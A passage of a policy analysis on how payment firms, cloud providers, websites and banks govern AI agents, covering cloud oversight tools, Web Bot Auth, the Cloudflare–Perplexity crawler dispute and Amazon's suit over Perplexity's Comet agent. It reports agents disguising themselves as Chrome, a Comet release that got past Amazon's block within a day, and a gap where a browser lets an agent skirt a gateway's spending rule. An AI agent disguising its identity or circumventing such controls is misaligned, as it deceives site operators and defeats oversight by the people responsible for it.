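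Another clause, like the Regulation E exception for co-workers, makes customers responsible if they give "someone" their login details and that person exceeds their authority. Whether this covers an agent is just as unclear, since the clause later refers to "that individual". PayPal's *Policy Updates* (2026), its US notices from September, contains no changes about agents, and neither do the changes it announced for 13 European countries in November.

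PayPal's agreement also bars account holders, including buyers, from using PayPal in a way that a card network reasonably believes breaks the network's rules. If a network requires AI agents to be registered and a buyer's unregistered agent pays with a card through PayPal, PayPal might treat the payment as a breach and limit the buyer's account, even if the buyer has never heard of the rule.

### Where the comparison with agents works

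AI developers often sell their agents, and one that charges users a monthly fee needs an acquirer or processor like any other merchant. A network that considered the product harmful to its brand could put pressure on the developer through those companies, the same chain through which pressure reached Valve. That would hurt the developer even if the agent never used a card.

Rules for sellers also limit what an agent can buy. Stripe's terms forbid business users from using its service to transact with "any Prohibited or Restricted Business" without approval. A company whose agent pays through Stripe could break this rule if the agent ordered from such a business, so the company would need to build Stripe's list of these businesses into the agent's spending controls.

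The tendency to refuse too much probably applies to agents too. A faulty agent might send 40 orders to a small shop over a weekend, and issuers might decline 35 of them. If the shop's only other orders were ten that went through, its approval rate would be 30%, and one more decline would put it below Checkout.com's threshold for investigating. The shop would have done nothing wrong, but the simplest way to protect itself would be to block agents, even if no network had banned them.

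The comparison is weaker when an agent is only buying something, such as a kettle. The user has no merchant account for an acquirer to close, so a refusal has to come through the issuer, the token, the wallet or the shop's website. Networks also require merchants to accept valid cards, which protects buyers but didn't protect sellers like Backpage. A seller must identify itself to an acquirer to take card payments, whereas an agent can enter a card number and look like a person.

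WikiLeaks lost most of its income when payment companies refused to serve it. If they refuse an AI agent, the shopper can usually still buy the item by hand. The developer has more to lose, because users won't keep paying for an agent that can't complete a purchase. The developer might also have less legal protection than Backpage, which won its case because a public official had tried to suppress its speech. If Visa refused a developer on its own initiative, the developer would probably have to rely on its contract or on competition law.

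## What cloud providers' terms and tools let agents do

Many agents run on servers that their developers or users rent from AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, the three largest cloud providers. These companies set contract terms that limit what customers may do, sell tools that customers can use to restrict their own agents, and can cut off a customer's access.

### The rules depend on what the customer rents

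Suppose a landlord runs an agent that orders spare parts for rented flats. If the landlord rents only an ordinary AWS server and the agent calls an AI model elsewhere, the main limits are in AWS's acceptable-use policy, last updated in July 2021 (AWS, 2021). Its six short prohibitions cover such things as fraud, spam and attacks on other computers. Google Cloud's general policy is similar. Neither has a rule about agents, so the landlord's agent can order a boiler part without anyone's approval.

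More rules apply if the landlord uses the provider's AI services, such as Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to models from several developers. Under its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) requires customers who use AI for "consequential decisions" to assess the risks and arrange appropriate human oversight. The policy's examples include hiring, medical diagnosis and access to housing.

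Microsoft has the most detailed rules on agents. In April 2025, it added a section on autonomous systems to its code of conduct for enterprise AI services. Customers whose systems act with little or no human involvement must make sure that people can monitor the systems, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate, especially if an action is sensitive or irreversible. They must also document each system's capabilities and how it makes decisions.

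Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has one comparable clause, which forbids certain harmful automated decisions without human supervision. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also refer to Google's separate terms for "Agentic AI Services".

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous action | Allowed; the customer is responsible for what the AI does or fails to do | Allowed if people can monitor the system and intervene | No rule in the general policy; separate terms for agentic services |
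| Human review | "Appropriate" oversight of consequential decisions | "Appropriate" oversight of decisions and actions with serious effects on a person | Supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk fields |
| High-risk uses | Include health, housing, jobs, credit and legal advice | Include effects on legal or financial position, jobs and human rights | Include jobs, healthcare, finance, housing and insurance |
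| Monitoring of AI services | Automated abuse detection; storage of some models' traffic | Abuse monitoring, which Microsoft can modify for approved customers | Automated classifiers; storage of suspicious prompts for up to 30 days |
| Suspension | Immediately upon notice, for listed reasons | At Microsoft's "sole discretion" | Usually after a warning, but without one in a security emergency |

If the landlord also asks the agent to reject rental applications, all three companies require human involvement. Their policies cover shopping in much less detail and set no price above which a person must approve an order. Microsoft's rule could apply to a purchase large enough to affect someone's financial position, but the company doesn't give a figure.

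The word "appropriate" in AWS's and Microsoft's rules lets customers match oversight to the risk, but a customer can't be sure in advance that a weekly check of the agent's orders is enough.

### How a model developer's policy reaches a cloud customer

Suppose the landlord picks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller, and anyone who uses Claude there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. Those terms include Anthropic's usage policy, which also applies to the customer's own users. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests from Anthropic to verify the customer's identity and use of the model.

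The landlord has contracts with both AWS and Anthropic, and either company can suspend access to Claude. By contrast, Visa's rules apply to a shop only through the shop's acquirer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more specific than AWS's own policy. It treats ranking a rental application as a high-risk recommendation. A qualified person with authority to change the ranking must review it before the landlord acts on it, and the landlord must tell applicants that AI was involved. Anthropic exempts some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim, but doesn't list approving a tenant among them. Once a person has made the decision, the agent can carry it out without further review.

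In an earlier update, Anthropic limited these requirements to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, so a firm that screens tenants for other companies may now have a new duty. This change affects AWS customers without AWS having to change its own policy.

Anthropic also makes users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools, and forbids users to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a shop bans bots and the landlord's agent poses as a human shopper, the landlord may be breaking Anthropic's rules as well as the shop's. Anthropic could suspend the landlord's access even if the shop does nothing.

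A customer who dislikes one developer's policy can often choose another model. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the developer's policy before building, since some restrictions have no exceptions. Bedrock also offers several Qwen models under the licences Alibaba published with them. These models are subject to AWS's policy but not Anthropic's.

### Who sees what the agent is doing

On Bedrock, AWS monitors compliance with the model developers' policies as well as its own. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in early November 2026 AWS stored all inputs and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff could review whatever automated classifiers flagged. It kept only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models. Eligible customers could arrange for AWS to retain nothing, although that option was due to end on 31 December for the two Claude models.

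AWS doesn't pass the stored traffic to the model developers. Its service terms, updated in May, let it give them information about a customer's usage but not the content (AWS, 2026). AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, in which Anthropic processes the content itself, outside AWS. A customer's choice of service for using Anthropic's models can therefore determine which company sees its prompts.

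Data retention matters more for agents than for chatbots. A shopping agent may send the model its user's instructions and every web page it opens, so 30 days of stored traffic could provide a detailed record of what the agent read, considered and bought.

But this record may not show whether the customer complied. AWS could see Claude rank ten applicants for a flat without knowing whether the landlord read the ranking before rejecting nine of them. If AWS suspects a violation, it can email the customer to ask about their use and suspend access if they don't reply.

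### Identities, permissions and logs

Cloud providers also sell tools for controlling agents. AWS's main set is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which it released in October 2025. Suppose the landlord's agent has to order a part from a supplier's system:

1. The agent has its own identity, separate from the landlord's. When the landlord logs in, AgentCore issues a token that records both the agent and the person it is working for.
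2. The agent asks for access to the supplier's system. AgentCore keeps passwords and access tokens in a store called a vault, and it can give the agent a token that covers only certain actions, once the landlord has consented.
3. The agent calls the supplier's ordering tool through a gateway. The gateway can check the call against rules that the landlord has written, such as a ban on orders above $200. The check runs outside the AI model, so the model can't talk its way past it.
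4. AWS's monitoring tools record the activity, in as much detail as the landlord has chosen.

The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If the landlord also gives the agent a web browser, the agent could fill in the order form on the supplier's website, where the $200 rule doesn't apply. Many agents already order that way, so this is a serious gap unless the customer restricts the browser too.

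Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each of a company's agents an identity in the company's directory, alongside its employees, and links each agent to a human sponsor. When an agent asks to use a company system, Microsoft's software can check rules set by the company's administrators and refuse access if the agent's behaviour looks risky. A related product, Agent 365, lists a company's agents so that administrators can find and block them. Because a company can't control agents it doesn't know about, one with hundreds of agents may need this list more than any spending limit.

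The customer chooses most of the settings, but the defaults matter because busy customers may never change them:

| Control | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| AWS permissions | Limit which AWS services and data an agent can use | Deny everything that the customer hasn't allowed |
| AgentCore sessions | End an agent's run | After 15 minutes idle or 8 hours in total |
| AgentCore gateway rules | Block particular tool calls, such as large orders | No rules until the customer writes them |
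| Bedrock prompt logs | Give the customer a record of what the agent sent to the model and received | Off |
| AWS budgets | Warn about spending on AWS itself, or trigger a response | No spending cap on a paid account |
| Microsoft access rules for agents | Refuse an agent access to company systems | Mostly left to administrators |

These defaults restrict access but do little to limit spending or keep records. A new agent can't open the landlord's files on AWS until someone allows it. But if the agent is allowed to start servers and starts 50 by mistake, AWS will bill the landlord for all of them. With prompt logging off, the landlord may have no record in Bedrock of why the agent did it, even though AWS keeps the same traffic for 30 days to detect abuse.

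AWS has one tool that deals directly with agents' purchases, AgentCore Payments, which passes messages between an agent, an outside wallet provider and a seller. AWS says it never holds the money, and it makes the customer solely responsible for transactions and disputes. Customers must add whatever safeguards suit their use, such as having a person approve payments. AWS also reserves the right to limit the amount, number or frequency of payments at any time, and to stop supporting a wallet provider.

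The service was a preview in May. AWS dropped that label in September, according to ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline*. AWS could impose a $50 limit on every agent that pays through the service without consulting anyone. A customer who objected could have the agent pay with a card token instead.

### Parler and the Israeli military unit

The customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use is a security risk, may be fraudulent or could expose AWS or others to liability. AWS can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Amazon removed WikiLeaks in 2010, an early example of a provider dropping a controversial customer.

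Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler that it would suspend Parler's account on the night of 10 January. AWS said that over several weeks it had reported to Parler 98 posts that clearly encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material.

Parler sued, arguing among other things that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler hadn't shown it was likely to win, because the contract allowed AWS to act at once in some circumstances. Parler came back online with another host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline. Anyone with an account could read the posts, so AWS didn't need to inspect Parler's private data to find them.

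Microsoft had a much harder time finding out what its customer was doing. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

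Microsoft opened another review. It said it relied on its own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal documents, and didn't read the unit's files because it had promised customers privacy. The records supported parts of the reporting, such as details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, saying it doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that by then the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands and planned to put it on AWS.

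An agent that attacks websites or floods them with orders is more like the Parler case, since its victims can see the harm and complain to the host. An agent that spies on tenants for a landlord is more like the second case, because the host may learn of it only from a journalist or a former employee. By then the customer may have moved to another host.

### What governments have asked of cloud providers

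In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that companies that rent out computing power could take on a more formal role in helping governments regulate advanced AI. They could secure AI systems against theft and attack, keep records for policymakers, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them.

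Verification doesn't require reading customers' data. Heim and colleagues argued that providers can often use technical and billing information they already have to tell whether a customer is training a large model or merely running one, and how much computing power it has used. This works best for the largest training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 calculations. A provider would almost certainly notice a training run of that size, because it would occupy 10,000 chips for more than nine months if each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

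The landlord's agent might need only one small server and a few hundred calls to a model. Its computing use would look like that of many other business programs, whether it was ordering boiler parts or using stolen cards. Heim and colleagues focused on frontier AI, the most advanced models, so their argument for verification doesn't carry over easily to agents. The other three roles carry over better, since AWS can secure its servers, keep account records and suspend the account of an agent's owner without knowing exactly what the agent does.

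In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as names, addresses and means of payment. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports came from Biden's 2023 order. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left the earlier one in place. The department hadn't issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Even a final rule would have done little to regulate agents, because the provider would have learned who rented a server but not what the agent on it was allowed to buy.

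Export controls have created a narrower duty for cloud providers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned them that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. It also published a list of warning signs.

The EU hasn't asked cloud providers to verify what their customers run either. Its AI Act mainly places duties on the companies that develop, supply or use AI systems. The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, instead makes it easier for customers to switch providers. Cloud providers must help them switch and, from January 2027, can't charge them for it. Competition authorities have also investigated how hard it is to leave the largest clouds.

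### Can the customer simply run the agent elsewhere?

The best argument that cloud providers regulate agents is that, besides writing rules, they can see some of the traffic, choose the default settings and shut an agent down within minutes. A developer that has built its agent around AgentCore's identities, gateway and logs would have to rebuild much of the agent to switch providers.

Most agents, though, have practical alternatives. The landlord could rent a plain server from a smaller host and use another developer's model, or avoid cloud providers altogether by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a computer at home. Bedrock's catalogue includes two open-weight Qwen coding models, with about 30 billion and 480 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the smaller needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. The larger needs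 about 240 gigabytes, which requires several expensive chips.

Self-hosting removes the cloud's rules and monitoring, but also its protections. The landlord would have to restart the agent after a power cut, store its passwords safely and write its spending limits. The smaller model would probably also make more mistakes than the best cloud models. A hobbyist might accept these drawbacks, but a company that needs thousands of reliable agents would find that much harder.

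Anthropic's rule on tenant rankings fails two of the six conditions for effective rulemaking, those on detecting breaches and on the lack of a practical alternative. Anthropic can penalise a landlord who breaks the rule, but neither Anthropic nor AWS can easily tell whether anyone reviewed a ranking, and the landlord can avoid the rule by switching to another model. AWS has the right to cap payments through AgentCore and can detect breaches of a cap more easily because it transmits the payment messages, but customers can still pay another way.

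If a landlord moves the agent from AWS to a home computer, AWS's contract no longer applies, but the agent still has to get into the supplier's website and pay for the part.

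## How websites and their infrastructure providers admit or block agents

An agent that can run and make payments still needs access to the shop's website. The shop, or the company that screens its traffic, can block the agent without involving a bank or card network, but must first detect that the visitor is an agent.

### How a site tells an agent from a person

Each time an agent requests a web page, it sends the site a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. The agent's developer can use the agent's real name, but can just as easily copy the string that Google's Chrome browser sends. A site can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages it asks bots not to open, but a bot that ignores the file can still open them.

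Sites therefore look for other signs that a visitor is software, such as an IP address from a data centre, which also makes card issuers suspicious, or forty pages opened in a minute. They may give a visitor they suspect a puzzle to solve, slow its connection or refuse to send the page.

These signs are least useful when the agent works inside the user's own browser. The agent then uses the user's home connection and logged-in account, so it looks much like the customer to the shop.

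An online shop that blocks agents loses sales when its software mistakes people for agents. If 100 of its 10,000 visitors are agents, and the software catches 90% of them but also misidentifies 1% of the people, the shop will block 90 agents and 99 people. It would lose fewer customers if agents identified themselves in a way that impostors couldn't copy.

### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth, on which Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, is a method for doing this. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the early drafts, and in 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group to develop it. It works in four steps:

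1. **Key publication.** The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. **Signature.** The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the shop's domain, and the request also gives the location of the directory, a label for the key, and the times between which the signature is valid.
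3. **Verification.** The shop, or the company that screens its traffic, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired.
4. **Decision.** The shop admits the agent, limits it to certain pages or refuses it. Web Bot Auth leaves this choice to the shop.

Visa adds its own registry to Web Bot Auth, which otherwise lets anyone publish a key. A fraudster can buy a domain name, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The signature proves only that the request came from whoever controls that domain, and the shop still has to decide which domains to trust. Few shops will research hundreds of agent developers, so most will probably leave the decision to the company that screens their traffic.

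### Cloudflare's list and its default settings

Cloudflare says it serves about a fifth of all websites. It scores each request from 1 to 99, where a low score means that software probably sent it. It also keeps a list of verified bots, such as search engines' crawlers, which site owners can let through. In August 2025 it added a category called signed agents, for agents that act for a user and identify themselves with Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was among the first agents listed. Developers apply to Cloudflare, which decides whether to list their agents.

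Cloudflare also chooses the default settings for new customers. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on new sites unless the owner chose to allow them. More than a million customers had already turned on an optional version of the block, so many owners wanted it. The default was aimed at crawlers that copy pages for AI developers, which differ from agents that make purchases. But it showed that Cloudflare could change how a large part of the web treats a type of bot by changing one setting.

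A month later, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, forbidden all bots in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity's service about the sites. The service answered with details from their pages. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, an undeclared one identified itself as Chrome and changed its IP addresses. It estimated that this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave all its customers, including those on free plans, a rule that blocked the crawler.

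Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers for software to use. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling, so a site's rules for crawlers shouldn't apply. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that something fetched forbidden pages for Perplexity's answers, but it gives little evidence of how many of the daily requests were Perplexity's. The second argument has some support in industry practice, since Google also says its tools for fetching a page at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt.

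### Does one company's list become a licence?

*The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers* (2025), an essay on the blog Positive Blue, objected to signed agents soon after Cloudflare announced them. It argued that agents should be able to prove who they are through open standards, as websites do, without registering with one company. If enough sites rely on Cloudflare's list, agents will need something like a licence from Cloudflare to use the web, even though no legislature requires it.

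Cloudflare says that site owners make the final decision on whether to admit or block an agent, and that anyone can check a Web Bot Auth signature. In October 2025 it also proposed a common format for lists of bots and their keys, so that other organisations could publish their own lists.

The other lists would reduce Cloudflare's power if site owners used them, but many owners never change a default. An owner who disagrees with Cloudflare can write an exception or move to a competitor, but a developer that Cloudflare refuses has to persuade owners one by one. For now, the developer can often reach sites anyway by running the agent in the user's own browser, as Perplexity did on Amazon.

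### Why Amazon sued Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a lamp on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

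Before the Comet browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October and sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reports that the complaint argued a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful.

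Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a site can withdraw another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this ruling to AI agents.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She thought the question was close, but found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity, regardless of what its customers had allowed. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. She gave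 Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to intervene, and that court suspended the order before it took effect.

### Why the appeals court decided that the user had accessed Amazon

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. At the hearing in June, the judges asked who had done so. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

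On 4 August the court rejected that picture and vacated the injunction. The law firm WSGR sets out its reasoning:

1. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. They receive screenshots from the user's computer and return instructions, and only the user's browser asks Amazon for pages.
2. Perplexity doesn't gain entry through the Assistant either. The user enters Amazon's site, with the Assistant's help.
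3. The Assistant can't be the one that accesses the site, because the law refers to a person and the Assistant is a tool, however advanced it is.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The CFAA's wording is the same in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling for Amazon might have made customers who used Comet criminally liable. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

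Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter because the court focused mostly on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), the court considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm, since users who chose the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon. Amazon's evidence of a security risk was limited too.

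### Why the ruling protects fewer agents than it seems to

The court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only what "access" means in the two hacking laws as applied to this Assistant, based on the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

The ruling clearly benefits an agent only if its browser runs on the user's computer. If the browser runs on a rented server, the developer's own computers may be contacting Amazon, even if the user gave the same instructions. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to move agents onto users' computers, where shops find them hardest to detect.

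The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". Amazon can therefore still forbid its customers to shop with Comet, though it may not be able to treat Perplexity as a hacker. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but thought Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

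The Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that server evidence contradicts. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the first step of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would no longer hold.

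### The case for the shop and the case for the shopper

Amazon argues that a site's owner is best placed to protect its customers from agents that go wrong. In its request for a rehearing, it warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). An agent misled by a dishonest web page could misuse the addresses, payment details and past orders in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

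Perplexity argues that customers are entitled to help. It said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive reports. A customer could ask a friend to log in and place the order, and Perplexity sees no reason to treat software differently. The case also affects journalists and researchers who study online platforms with tools that rely on users' accounts in much the same way, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union. If Amazon's reading of the law were right, that research could be illegal too.

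Amazon has commercial reasons for blocking outside agents. Its shopping assistant, Rufus, reached more than 300 million users in 2025 and brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Outside agents may skip the adverts that sellers pay Amazon to display. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, however, orders goods from other shops' websites, and in early 2026 some small merchants complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

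Amazon's case for making agents identify themselves is better than its case for excluding them. A shop can hardly investigate a faulty agent it can't recognise. But Amazon had already said it would refuse Perplexity's Assistant, so an accurate user-agent string would only have got the Assistant blocked sooner. Developers will have little reason to make their agents sign requests until shops admit some agents that do.

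### What other merchants' terms say

Amazon isn't unusual in wanting control over agents, but large merchants' terms differ in what they forbid:

| Company | Its rule on agents | Approved ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Agents must identify themselves, and Amazon may refuse them | Amazon's permission |
| eBay | Since February 2026, no "buy-for-me agents" or bots run by language models | eBay's express permission |
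| Shopify, which hosts other merchants' stores | The standard robots.txt of 2025 bars agents that complete payment without a final review | A person's review, or Shopify's own checkout tools |
| Walmart | A general ban on automated tools that gather content from its site | Agreements with OpenAI and Google |
| Target | Terms updated in 2026 treat an authorised agent's purchase as the customer's own | Partners' agents |

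An agent that fills a basket and waits for its user to approve the order would satisfy Shopify's rule on payment, but it would still need eBay's permission. Target's terms focus more on who pays for mistakes. If a customer's agent orders the wrong item, the customer has to rely on the ordinary returns policy.

Deals with OpenAI or Google give a merchant a say in how the agent presents its goods. These deals also favour large developers, because Walmart is unlikely to negotiate with every start-up that builds a shopping agent.

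### What a site can still do

Amazon didn't have to let agents in after losing its hacking claim. On 20 September, ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider, it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon showed users a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". It said Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse couldn't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

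A website can block an agent immediately without going to court, but the developer may find a way around the block, as Perplexity did within a day. Before August, Amazon could threaten to treat such a workaround as hacking. That threat is now much weaker in the states the Ninth Circuit covers if the agent runs in the user's browser. A site can respond by adding more login checks and limiting how fast visitors can open pages, but this will also annoy some human customers.

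The site can also enforce its contract against the user. Amazon could close the account of a customer who keeps sending an unauthorised agent, without going to court. Few people would risk losing their account to save a few minutes of shopping. But Amazon would be punishing its own customers, who may not know they've broken a rule. Eric Goldman, a law professor who also commented on the ruling, worried that more such terms could expose people to legal trouble over ordinary browsing.

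A contract claim against the developer is harder, because the site must show that the developer agreed to its terms or wrongly caused customers to break them. Such a claim can still succeed. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. hiQ had also used fake profiles, so its loss doesn't mean Perplexity will lose.

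Other claims look less promising. In California, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) generally requires harm to the site's computers, and an agent that opens a few pages to buy a lamp does almost none. A site might instead argue that a developer broke copyright law by bypassing a technical barrier, but the Ninth Circuit left that question open.

Amazon can therefore set a rule for agents in its own store and enforce much of it without going to court. But shoppers can still place the order themselves or shop elsewhere, and developers can send their agents to other stores.

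## How outside software gained access to bank accounts

Banks and software companies argued over who may use a customer's account long before Amazon sued Perplexity. In the late 1990s, outside companies began offering to show people all their bank balances in one place, and later to make payments for them. At first they logged in with the customer's password, whether or not the bank agreed. Some banks then negotiated contracts with them, and in Europe legislators decided who could have access.

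### Logging in as the customer

In screen-scraping, a user who wants a budgeting app to track their bank accounts gives the app the username and password for each one. Software then logs in as the user and copies the balances and payments from the banks' web pages. A data aggregator, such as Plaid or Yodlee, often does this for many apps at once.

The app needs only the balances, but the password may also let it send money. The bank sees a correct password from an unfamiliar computer, which could equally be a thief's. If the user stops trusting the app, the surest way to end its access is to change the password, but that also cuts off every other app that uses it.

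Banks tried to keep scrapers out, as Amazon now does with agents. In November 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo were disrupting the flow of data to personal-finance sites. German banks' contracts forbade customers from typing their banking codes into outside payment services. Germany's Federal Cartel Office ruled in 2016 that these terms broke competition law. It didn't accept that security required them and found that they held back rivals to the banks' own payment service.

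Plaid, which scraped account data, agreed in 2021 to pay $58 million to settle claims that it had used login pages resembling those of users' banks to collect more data than the users had allowed. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

Scraping remains common in the United States, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). AI may make it easier, because an ordinary scraper can fail when a bank redesigns a page, while an AI agent can often work out the new layout. *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026), a presentation by the US data-sharing standards body Financial Data Exchange, lists the choice between scraping and the "front door" as an open question for agents.

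### JPMorgan sends a bill

Banks give outside software authorized access through an application programming interface (API), a connection that a bank builds for other companies' software. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to share, and the bank gives the app a token in place of the password. The bank can cancel one app's token without affecting the others. Banks and aggregators negotiate the terms, which Consumer Finance Monitor says can cover liability, insurance, audits, technical service levels and fees.

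Fees became the main dispute in July 2025. JPMorgan told aggregators that it would start charging for access to customers' data, with the highest prices for companies focused on payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). Forbes reported that the fees could cost Plaid $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue.

JPMorgan complained about the volume of requests. According to an internal memo reported by CNBC, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and only 13% came from customers making a transaction. The other requests, about 1.6 billion, may still have been wanted, because a budgeting app that updates balances overnight is doing what its user asked. But they used JPMorgan's systems, and an AI agent that checks a balance before every purchase would add more such requests.

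JPMorgan also had a commercial reason to charge payment companies more. It earns fees when customers pay by card, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the bank may have set the higher prices to discourage payments directly from bank accounts. JPMorgan said it was concerned that such payments may give consumers less protection than card payments, and the two explanations could both be true.

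In September 2025 JPMorgan and Plaid announced an agreement that included prices, which they didn't publish. By November, according to CNBC, the companies behind more than 95% of the data requests JPMorgan received had agreed to pay it.

An app can't get a JPMorgan customer's balance from another bank, and few people would switch banks to use a budgeting app. Aggregators therefore had little choice but to negotiate. Unless a public authority limits the fees for access to customers' data, JPMorgan can largely set them itself.

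### The EU made banks accept a licence

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2, took most of the decision about outside access away from banks. It has applied since January 2018 and covers companies that read payment accounts or start payments from them. A company with the right licence can access an account if the customer consents, and the bank can't require a contract first.

Say a company offers an AI agent that pays its users' gas bills directly from their bank accounts:

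1. The company applies to the financial regulator in its home country. It needs at least €50,000 in capital, insurance or a similar guarantee, suitable managers and documented security procedures. A company that only reads accounts has lighter requirements and no minimum capital. The regulator must decide within three months of receiving a complete application.
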